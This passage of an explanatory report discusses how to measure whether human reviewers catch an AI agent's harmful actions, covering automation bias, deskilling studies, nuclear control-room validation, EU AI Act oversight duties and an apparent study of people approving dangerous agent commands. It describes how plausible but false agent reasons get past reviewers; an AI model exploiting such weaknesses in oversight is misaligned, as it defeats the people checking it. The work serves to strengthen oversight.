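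Asking reviewers how suspicious each case looks would tell researchers more than a yes or no. Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, describe a Dutch trial that did this during ordinary screening. After each examination, the radiologist swiped across a coloured bar on a tablet, from "normal" to "malignant". The trial collected 42,215 ratings from 21 radiologists, and in a pilot session the extra step slowed one radiologist by about 8%. Once the researchers know which women had cancer, they can calculate how well the ratings separate cancers from normal cases at different points in a session, without adding any cancers to the workload. The desk could use the same method, but it would have to find out which of its approved actions were harmful.

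## Choosing the AI's errors and letting reviewers get used to the AI

A test can copy the job's pace, hours and share of bad cases and still give the wrong catch rate, because reviewers catch some of the AI's mistakes more easily than others. They also check its work differently once they have worked with it for months and seen it be right thousands of times.

### How a reliable AI weakens checking

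Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Complacency is the closely related habit of checking a machine less because it is usually right.

Suppose the invented desk's agents attach a short reason to each action, such as "supplier confirmed new bank details by email". A new reviewer checks each reason against the supplier's record. But 199 out of 200 actions are acceptable, and the queue grows during each check, so after some weeks the reviewer opens the record only when the reason looks odd. Then a harmful action arrives with a plausible reason, and the reviewer approves it without seeing the evidence against it. Nobody tells the reviewer about the mistake, so they still think the lighter check is good enough.

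The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted labelling task. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

A more reliable AI can therefore bring less benefit than expected. If an update halves the desk's harmful actions from 6 a day to 3, but the reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 70% to 40%, 1.8 harmful actions get through each day, the same number as before. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects this problem to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about the situation when they have to step in.

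### What experiments with professionals found

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
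|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each drop is the loss of good advice, because accuracy with wrong suggestions is compared with accuracy with correct ones, not with unaided reading. Sánchez adds that AI systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The size of the drop in ordinary screening is therefore unknown. It could be larger, since so many wrong suggestions may have made the radiologists warier than they would be at work.

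An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews did include unaided reading. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median catch rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The additional misses with the AI were omission errors. The study was small, and its designers had included an unusually large number of AI errors.

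Trained people can still be misled by an AI's errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

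Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of 7% among pathology experts, and earlier medical studies found between 6% and 11%. But the 7% is a share of all the experts' decisions, including those in which the AI was right, so it is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors they caught. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, people can follow wrong advice in at most 10% of their decisions, even if they catch none of its errors.

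People can also trust an AI too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they accepted wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The experiment covered only commission errors, so it did not measure how often people miss what an AI fails to flag.

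The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing work that matched their jobs found much weaker evidence or none. Dratsch's radiologists, who read the kind of image they read at work, are an exception.

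### Testing the person and the AI together

Organisations often test the AI alone and assume that a competent person will catch its mistakes. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed joint activity testing to examine that assumption. The method, described in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), measures how people perform with the AI when it does well, moderately or badly, and reports the results for each case separately.

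Their study in *npj Digital Medicine* applied the method to 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant judged 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they worked with no AI help, with an AI's predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes marking the relevant data, or with both.

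Participants' concern ratings separated emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% would mean that the ratings no longer separated the two groups at all, and a larger loss would mean that participants worried more about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

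Participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, even though the evidence was on the screen. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the notes on relevant data had little influence when the prediction also appeared, as a solid red bar. The algorithm also did poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it, and participants got those cases wrong when they saw its misleading predictions.

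An average would hide this. Suppose an AI gave its best advice in 95 cases out of 100 and its worst in the other 5. If we take the midpoints of the two ranges, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, people would do about 52% better on average, and the five patients they misjudged would hardly affect the result. The exact percentages may not carry over to experienced staff, since nearly all the participants were students. Morey and colleagues are also describing a method they developed themselves, but the study is unusually large for its kind.

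For reviewers at the desk, the agent's stated reason serves as the AI's advice. The test should include harmful actions with weak reasons, harmful actions with convincing but false reasons, and acceptable actions that the agent explains badly. The desk should report the catch rate separately for weak and convincing reasons. The acceptable actions will show whether reviewers judge the action itself or only how well the agent explains it.

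### Experienced staff who resisted wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what happened when a real tool gave experienced staff wrong scores. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, investigation was "mandatory" unless a supervisor approved a different decision.

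A technical fault then fed some wrong data into the tool. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

Later outcomes also supported the workers' choices. Among the calls scored 11 to 15 that the workers chose to investigate, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others. The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

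De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons for these results. The workers could consult the call and the county's records directly, so the fault did not corrupt everything they saw. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The nursing students had independent evidence too, but they had less experience and were judging historical cases. No study has separated the effects of these factors.

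The result is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and the correct score is itself only a prediction. The researchers also analysed past decisions, so they could not vary the conditions. Even so, the result shows that a laboratory test can make experienced staff look more gullible than they are at work, especially if it leaves out records they normally consult.

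### Real, edited and invented errors

A test designer can take errors from the AI's logs, edit its correct outputs to make them wrong, or make up errors from scratch. Each choice biases the catch rate differently.

Logged errors are the most realistic, but a log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose the desk has 60 harmful actions in ten days. Half are easy to spot, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of stopping each one. The other half are hard, and the chance is 50%. Reviewers would stop 27 easy ones and 15 hard ones, or 70% overall. If the desk builds its test from those 42, the expected catch rate is about 76%. If it uses the 18 that reviewers missed and that were discovered through complaints, the expected rate is about 57%.

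A random sample of past actions would avoid the bias, but only about one approved action in 650 was harmful, so a specialist would have to re-examine thousands to find a few harmful ones. The desk can combine a random sample of approvals with the stopped actions, giving more weight to each harmful action found in the sample, because it also represents approvals that nobody re-examined. It should also drop errors that the current version of the agents no longer makes.

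Editing the AI's outputs lets the designer control how serious and how obvious an error is, while keeping the AI's usual style. The physician trial used this method. According to its MedPath registration, the errors were to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by trained doctors. The last condition is fair to participants, but it excludes errors nobody could have spotted, so the catch rate will overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch at work. Editing can also leave clues. If the designer changes the account number in a payment but not the reason the agent gave for it, the mismatch may expose the error.

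Invented errors are the easiest to produce and can cover harms that have not happened yet. They tend to be too obvious, because a designer who wants a clear right answer will choose a blatant error. The command that 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused was one of these. If an agent's real mistakes are harder to recognise, the same testers would catch even fewer of them.

Which cases the AI gets wrong matters as much as the source of the errors. In the Dratsch experiment, the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, whereas a real AI makes errors on the kinds of cases it handles badly. Spreading errors evenly over all the cases will make the test too easy if the AI struggles with the same cases as people do, and too hard if it fails on cases that people find simple, as the nurses' algorithm sometimes did.

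The best set for the desk would combine logged and edited errors, and the desk should report the catch rate separately for each kind. Before the test, it can ask somebody who knows the agents well to sort the errors into the two kinds. If that person can do this reliably, the edited errors contain clues that reviewers could also use.

### Sampling by severity and plausibility

In a single catch rate, missing a duplicate reminder email counts as much as missing a fraudulent payment of £50,000. Serious errors need deliberate sampling because they are usually rare, and a random sample may contain only two or three. Plausible errors need it too, because reviewers are most likely to approve them.

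Severity depends on how much damage the action does and whether anybody can reverse it. To rate plausibility, the desk could ask two experienced people who will not take the test to judge each harmful action from the agent's reason alone. If they would approve the action, it counts as plausible. They should then examine it with all the records and no time limit. If they still cannot see the harm, even careful reviewers would have missed it, and the desk should count these cases separately.

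The desk can then test the same number of harmful actions of each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is at work. With 25 of each, the results might look like this:

| Kind of harmful action | Share of harmful actions at work | Stopped in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and obvious | 50% | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Minor and plausible | 30% | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Serious and obvious | 10% | 24 of 25 (96%) |
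| Serious and plausible | 10% | 10 of 25 (40%) |

Reviewers stopped 70 of the 100 actions in the test. Weighting each kind of action by its share at work gives an estimated catch rate of 75%. For serious actions alone, the rate is 68%, which is the figure a manager worried about large losses should look at. The lowest catch rate for any group of actions, 40%, has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the desk should test more actions of that kind and fewer minor, obvious ones.

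The shares at work are uncertain because they depend partly on errors that nobody noticed. If 60% of harmful actions were plausible instead of 40%, with the same split of severity within each group, the estimated catch rate would fall to 66%. The desk should calculate the catch rate with several reasonable sets of weights and report the range.

### Testing people who know the AI

A reviewer at the desk will have seen about 14,400 actions after 60 working days, around 72 of them harmful. Ten correct suggestions at the start of an experiment reproduce little of that experience. A newcomer may check everything because the system is unfamiliar, and so catch a larger share of the harmful actions than an experienced reviewer. But a newcomer may also wrongly stop more actions, or not yet know which kinds of payment the agents tend to get wrong. It is hard to predict which way testing newcomers will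 bias the results for a particular job.

Using an AI does not necessarily teach people how reliable it is. Sánchez cites a sepsis alert used at hundreds of American hospitals. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Nobody had noticed this in routine use, because each clinician saw one patient at a time. The desk's reviewers rarely learn about their misses either, so they may come to trust an unreliable AI.

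The desk should therefore test people who have used the agents for several months, and test them again later with different cases of equal difficulty. Testing reviewers only when they start would miss complacency that develops later. The desk should also retest after a major update, because reviewers may trust the agents as much as before even though the agents now make different mistakes. With 100 harmful actions in each test, the difference between two results has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the tests would clearly detect only a large change.

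### Loss of unaided skill

Long use of an AI could also weaken the skills that people need to check it. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors used it for some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced.

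In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they started using AI and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, criticises the study because it was observational, because it is unclear whether chance decided which later patients went without AI, and because it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

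The two groups of patients also differed. Women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so that change should have raised the detection rate. Other, unrecorded differences could still explain the fall.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that doctors may practise detection less once a tool does part of it, but argue that they may put the attention to better use elsewhere. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. They also pointed out that if AI does weaken unaided skill, trials that compare doctors with and without it may exaggerate its benefit.

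A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed, measuring the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
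|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The change from before to after was not statistically significant in either group. For experienced doctors, however, the uncertainty allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Also, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after people stop using AI. If so, the desk is closer to the Polish situation, because its reviewers never stop working with the agents.

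To check whether reviewers are losing skill, the desk can hide the agents' reasons for some actions in each test, so that reviewers have to judge those actions from the records alone. It should take the first measurement before reviewers start using the agents, if it still can. If the catch rate later falls only for actions that come with a reason, reviewers are probably relying on the reasons too much. If it falls for both kinds, they may be losing the ability to judge the actions themselves. Reviewers who joined after the agents arrived need particular attention, since they may never have learned to do the work without agents.

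## Choosing the reviewers and building the test setting

Besides realistic cases, hours and errors, a test needs the right people, an accurate copy of their screens, and conclusions that the data support. The most detailed method for this comes from nuclear power, where control-room operators, like reviewers of AI, mostly watch an automatic system that is working properly and have to step in when it isn't.

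### How regulators test a control room

In *Integrated System Validation*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) argue that the safety of a complex system depends on how operators, software and equipment work together, as well as on the reliability of each part. Engineers had previously considered a system sound once they had shown that its parts were reliable. In the report's method, whole crews work through ordinary operations, equipment failures and accidents in a full-size simulator of the finished control room, and testers compare their performance with criteria chosen in advance.

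The Commission's staff use a later manual, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), to review applicants' programmes. NuScale Power's *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024) shows how a designer of small reactors plans to run such a test.

Nobody can stage real accidents at a working plant, so the regulator has to infer from the simulator how crews would perform there. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues break that inference into four questions:

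1. Does the test represent the system, the people and the conditions of the job?
2. Does it measure what matters for safety?
3. Could the way the testers ran it have changed the result?
4. Do the data support the conclusion?

A bad answer to any of the four questions undermines the inference, but good answers to all four do not prove that a design will always work. A test can only give the design a chance to fail, so the test has to be demanding.

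### Matching the system, the people and the conditions

The screens and the plant's behaviour are the same for every crew, so the simulator should copy them closely. Operators and events vary, and no test can include them all, so testers have to choose a sample that covers the differences that affect performance, such as operators' experience.

If the simulator shows only the displays that a scenario needs, the test can miss problems such as reviewers losing time searching for the right display or getting distracted by another. The invented desk should therefore use a full copy of its approval software, not a spreadsheet of actions. The records in the software should look as they did when the agent proposed the action. If a supplier's file contains a fraud warning added a week later, the reviewer will have evidence that was not available at the time.

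The table lists the main threats under this first question and what each might look like at the desk. Most of the threats come from *Integrated System Validation*. The warning about volunteers comes from O'Hara and Wachtel's *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*.

| Threat | In a control-room test | At the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified system | The simulator leaves out interactions between plant systems | The test leaves out the supplier's message history |
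| Inaccurate screens | Some displays are missing or respond too fast | Records open instantly, but take ten seconds at work |
| Wrong people | Engineers or instructors stand in for operators | The agents' developers stand in for reviewers |
| Biased selection | Only volunteers, senior operators or the best crews take part | The manager picks the two best reviewers |
| Changes in the workforce | Qualification rules change after the test | Three of the five reviewers leave |
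| Narrow range of events | Crews face only the accidents that designers planned for | Reviewers face only kinds of harm that the agents have caused before |
| Oversimplified events | One clear fault occurs, with no distractions | A harmful action arrives when the queue is empty |

The rule against stand-ins is hard to follow for a new type of plant, which has no experienced operators yet. NuScale's plan allows former licensed operators, people with naval reactor experience and design engineers who know the plant to join the test crews. They must first complete operator training, and they cannot belong to the teams responsible for the control room's human factors or for running the test. But an engineer may still understand an unfamiliar fault better than an ordinary operator would, so the test crew may perform better than later crews will.

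All five of the desk's reviewers should take the test, so there is no need to use stand-ins or select a sample. An organisation with 200 reviewers would need a random sample, drawn separately from each shift and from new and experienced staff. The people who choose and rate the harmful actions cannot take the test, so this desk needs auditors, former reviewers or others from outside the desk to do that work.

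O'Hara and Wachtel also recommend including situations known to be difficult, such as a second fault behind the first, a sudden jump in workload, and circumstances designed to lead people into an error. Plants often suffer several failures at once, even though their designers plan for one. At the desk, the supplier database could go down during the busy hour, or a harmful action could arrive while the reviewer is still writing up the previous one.

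### Measuring more than the outcome

Checking only that the plant stayed within safe limits can miss a poor design, because skilled operators can make up for it by working harder, until they face more than they can handle. O'Hara and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how well operators do their tasks, how well they understand the state of the plant, and how heavy their workload is. They cite the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators' misreading of the situation contributed to the loss of critical safety functions.

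The desk's main outcome is the catch rate. The secondary outcomes are the false-alarm rate, the time per action, the backlog, how often reviewers open the supplier's record, and how much effort they report. Suppose two screen layouts both give a catch rate of 75%, but reviewers open the record for 80% of payments with the first layout and 30% with the second. Reviewers using the second layout probably rely more on the agents' stated reasons, so the desk should expect them to do worse when those reasons are convincing and false.

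Measuring behaviour can change it. If a tester asks an operator during a scenario what a gauge reads, the operator will look at the gauge. Asking reviewers to justify each approval could make them read more carefully than they do at work. The desk should record their behaviour silently and show questions only at natural breaks. A single effort rating at the end of the day would miss the strain of the busy hour, so reviewers should also rate their effort before lunch.

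The desk also needs a standard for judging the result. O'Hara and Wachtel describe four sources for one:

- A calculated requirement. The company might decide that it can tolerate an average of 1.8 harmful actions a day, which means catching 70% of the six.
- A benchmark, such as the catch rate of the staff who checked payments before the company had agents.
- A norm drawn from many similar systems. Few organisations publish catch rates, so the desk is unlikely to find one.
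- Expert judgement.

The desk should choose its standard before the test, because a manager who has already seen a result of 68% may be tempted to decide that 65% is enough.

### Keeping bias out of the procedure

If the least experienced crews always got the hardest scenarios, nobody could tell whether a bad result came from the crew or the scenario. O'Hara and Wachtel warn against always starting with the easy scenarios, since crews learn and tire as they go. NuScale plans to have at least two crews run each scenario, in different orders. It also varies the quiet period before something goes wrong, so crews cannot predict when it will happen.

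The desk can do this with software. If the test has 25 harmful actions of each of the four kinds (minor or serious, obvious or plausible), the software can randomly assign each reviewer five of each kind, for a total of 20 over four shifts. The number per shift should vary, perhaps from two to eight, because reviewers who expected five a day would relax after the fifth.

Testers can introduce bias without meaning to. If they designed the system, they may interpret doubtful results generously, and participants may hesitate to criticise it in front of them. O'Hara and colleagues therefore want the testers to have some independence from the designers. NuScale's plan lets design team members serve as testers, which the company compares to a plant's training department running its own operators' licence exams. NuScale relies on training and on agreement among the testers to limit bias, but agreement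 does not remove a bias they all share.

The desk's manager has an interest in showing that five reviewers are enough, and the agents' developers have an interest in showing that their agents are safe, so neither should run or score the test. Internal auditors could do both.

### Deciding whether the result is good enough

O'Hara and colleagues assume performance is unacceptable unless the test provides evidence otherwise. Starting from the opposite assumption can lead to a very different decision on the same data. Suppose the desk must catch at least 70% of harmful actions, and the auditors accept a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting their starting assumption when the true rate is exactly 70%.

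| Harmful actions in the test | Catches needed to pass, if unacceptable until shown otherwise | Catches needed to pass, if acceptable until shown otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 78 | 62 |
| 400 | about 296 | about 265 |

Under the second assumption, the smallest test is the easiest to pass, and even a desk that caught only half the harmful actions would pass it. The first assumption gives an organisation that wants to pass a reason to run a larger test, but some good desks will fail. With 100 harmful actions, a desk whose true catch rate is 80% would pass only about three times in four.

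In the hypothetical results given earlier, reviewers stopped 70 of 100 actions and the weighted catch rate was 75%. Those results would not pass, because the lower limit of the estimated weighted catch rate is about 68%. The desk might well be good enough, but these results don't show that it is.

O'Hara and Wachtel distinguish three causes of failure: a fault in the design, a fault in the test and a sample that was too small. The desk should investigate before running the test again, and should change something or test more cases. Repeating the same test unchanged will eventually produce a pass by luck.

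### When reviewers know that it is a test

People may behave differently when they know they are being tested. O'Hara and colleagues describe participants who want a particular outcome, try to give the testers what they seem to want, or guess how the results ought to vary and act accordingly. Participants may also try harder because somebody is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect.

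The simulator also changes how crews behave. They know that something will probably go wrong soon after a scenario starts, so they look out for it. They can follow safety procedures without worrying about lost electricity production, and their mistakes harm nobody. But they may avoid risks they would take if nobody were watching.

Most of these effects would raise the catch rate at the desk, but the lack of real consequences could also make some reviewers less careful, as with the mammogram tests.

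Blinding can help, although participants will still know they are being tested. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend a double-blind procedure where possible, so that neither participants nor the testers who deal with them know what to expect. But Pedro Trueba Alonso, an engineer at the Spanish company Tecnatom, argues in a paper in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) that observers work most efficiently when they know in advance what will happen and what the crew should do.

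A control-room crew's performance is hard to score without an informed observer. When people review an AI's actions, software can hold the list of harmful actions and score every decision, so the auditor who sits with the reviewers does not need to know which actions are harmful. An auditor who does not know cannot give them away with a glance or a pause.

Before the test, the desk should tell reviewers:

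- that it is a test, and that none of the actions will take effect
- what the software records and who will see it
- whether individual results can affect anyone's pay or job.

In the EU, data protection law requires employers to tell staff what personal data they collect and why. The desk can withhold the number, timing and kinds of harmful actions, as long as it explains them afterwards. It should also ask reviewers not to discuss the cases until everyone has finished, as NuScale asks its crews.

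Reviewers who fear for their jobs are likely to stop anything doubtful. The desk can honestly promise not to use the results against individuals, because a test with 20 harmful actions per person is too imprecise to judge one person, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

O'Hara and colleagues advise comparing behaviour in the simulator with behaviour in real systems where possible. The desk can compare false-alarm rates. Its rate at work is about 2%, and a test with 4,900 acceptable actions would measure a rate that low to within about 0.4 points. If reviewers wrongly stop 4% of the acceptable actions in the test and catch 80% of the harmful ones, the earlier formulas give a catch rate of about 70% at their usual threshold, and the desk should judge itself on the 70%.

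### A test specification for the desk

The specification below combines these answers with the earlier choices about the mix of cases, the hours and the AI's errors.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the share of harmful actions that the desk's reviewers stop under ordinary working conditions |
| Pass mark | The lower limit of the weighted catch rate is above 70%. The manager and the auditors sign this before the test |
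| Reviewers | All five, each with several months' experience of the agents |
| Setting | Usual desks, a full copy of the approval software, and records as they stood when the agent proposed each action |
| Actions | 5,000, of which 100 are harmful: 25 of each kind, from logs and from edited outputs |
| Hours | Four full shifts per reviewer, spread over a month, with two on consecutive days and the usual breaks |
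| Pace | About 250 actions a shift, with about 50 of them between ten and eleven |
| Other duties | Colleagues' questions from a script, and the usual write-up for every stop |
| Difficult conditions | One busy hour without the supplier database, and one pair of harmful actions close together |
| Allocation | Software deals the actions at random, with five harmful ones of each kind per reviewer |
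| Measures | Catch rate, false-alarm rate, time per action, records opened, backlog and reported effort |
| Testers | Internal auditors. The one in the room does not know which actions are harmful |
| Information for reviewers | The purpose, the recording and the use of results, but not the number or timing of harmful actions |
| Pilot | A former reviewer works one shift first, to find faults in the test. The result does not count |
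| Analysis | Both rates with margins of error, by kind of harm and by half of shift, adjusted if the false-alarm rate differs from that at work |
| Report | The result, every departure from this plan, and any differences between the test and the job |

The last row matters because some differences between the test and the real work will remain. For example, the test has a higher share of harmful actions, so the measured catch rate is likely an upper limit.

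### Cost and other limits of simulation

The test takes about 20 reviewer shifts. If one reviewer is away from live work each day for a month and the desk doesn't pay for cover, the other four will have to handle 300 actions each, and their time per action will fall from 1.5 minutes to 1.2. The test would then weaken the desk's real review. The desk also has to pay specialists to find, edit and rate the harmful actions.

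Control-room tests cost far more per decision, because each needs a full simulator and a whole crew, so they involve few crews. If one crew in five would mishandle a scenario, there is a 64% chance that two crews would both get through it. Fourteen crews would all have to succeed to make a failure rate of one in five implausible. NuScale considers statistical analysis of its results impractical and relies on its experts to judge the margin of error. It also compares evidence such as logs, video and questionnaires. This can reveal faults even when a crew passes, but it cannot show how often other crews would fail.

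A test of the finished system also comes late. Alonso points out that testers have little time and few observers, and that a serious fault found at the end is expensive to correct. Alonso therefore recommends testing parts of the design earlier, so that the final test mostly confirms what the designers already know. The desk could try its screen layouts on 200 actions before committing to the full specification.

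A test cannot reproduce some parts of the job, however large its budget. O'Hara and colleagues mention that a test typically leaves out a plant's safety culture and its approach to procedures, both of which influence how people work. NuScale acknowledges that its simulator has no conflict between productivity and safety. At the payments desk, a tester can telephone the reviewer to ask why a payment is late, but the reviewer knows that no supplier is waiting for the money.

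### What the rules demand

US rules for nuclear plants, weapons and medical devices call for evidence of how people perform with a system. The US military distinguishes development tests, which examine parts of a system during engineering, from operational tests, which show whether military personnel can accomplish the mission with it. US law describes operational tests as field tests, under realistic combat conditions, of a weapon's use by typical military users. A major weapons programme normally has to complete them before full-scale production. These tests assess the people and the weapon together, so they show how well people catch the system's errors only if the testers choose to measure that.

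For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing the final design in realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each group of users. They perform the critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Fifteen people could all succeed even if the true failure rate were as high as 18%. Such a test is mainly meant to find mistakes in using the device. It would measure how often radiologists miss an AI's errors only if the manufacturer treated catching them as a critical task.

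Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or requires anyone to test them. A company might try to comply with training records alone, although a regulator could ask how it knows that the oversight works.

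These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The new dates apply to both suppliers and users, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the duties generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, with a separate rule for public authorities.

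The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). However, it allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 and other requirements for some products if existing product law gives at least equal protection. It also loosened the Article 4 duty to train staff about AI, which has applied since February 2025. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. Those that use high-risk systems will still need competent overseers (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

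| Rules | What they ask for | Evidence of people's performance |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reviews | Crews handle normal and emergency conditions in a simulator | Yes, against criteria chosen in advance |
| US weapons testing | Typical users, realistic combat conditions | Yes, for people and weapon together |
| US medical device guidance | At least 15 people per user group perform critical tasks | Yes, mainly mistakes in using the device |
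| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A design that allows effective oversight | No specific test of overseers |
| AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | Competent, trained overseers with authority | No measured performance |
| AI Act, Article 4 (since February 2025) | Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | None |

The invented desk probably falls outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as credit scoring, sorting job applications and controlling critical infrastructure, but not ordinary supplier payments. The desk would probably be covered if the agents began deciding which customers get credit. Software that reads mammograms generally counts as a medical device, so the 2028 date applies to it.

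Article 60 of the Act also lets suppliers of high-risk systems in the listed areas run trials in real-world conditions before sale, with an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. The amendment added Article 60a, which covers a further group of products, including vehicles and aircraft, and also requires a testing plan. A supplier could use such a trial to measure how many of the AI's errors its overseers catch, but neither article requires it to.

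## Worked example: testing people who approve an AI agent's commands

The specification for the payments desk can also serve as a checklist for judging other people's tests, such as Anthropic's August 2026 study of permission prompts in Claude Code. The study's 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, a result that is easy to misapply.

### What Anthropic did and found

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through the session, one dangerous command appeared on the screen in place of a real one, and the vendor recorded whether each tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

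The 143 refusals imply a true rate between about 11.5% and 15.7%, but that range accounts only for chance in who took part. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If it used ten, the result is precise for those ten and much less certain for other commands.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic check, an AI model that assesses a command before it runs. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, testers refused the other 137 commands that the check blocked.

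| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that were hard for the software to catch were apparently hard for people too. Having the testers review everything the check let through would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

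Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The fall was far steeper than among Norwegian radiologists, whose catch rate dropped by 7% of its starting value over nearly 300 mammograms. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then. If the timing was random, the earlier prompts probably caused most of the fall. If it depended on how the session went, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

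### Checking the study against the specification

| Item | Anthropic's study | Comparison with a developer's work |
|---|---|---|
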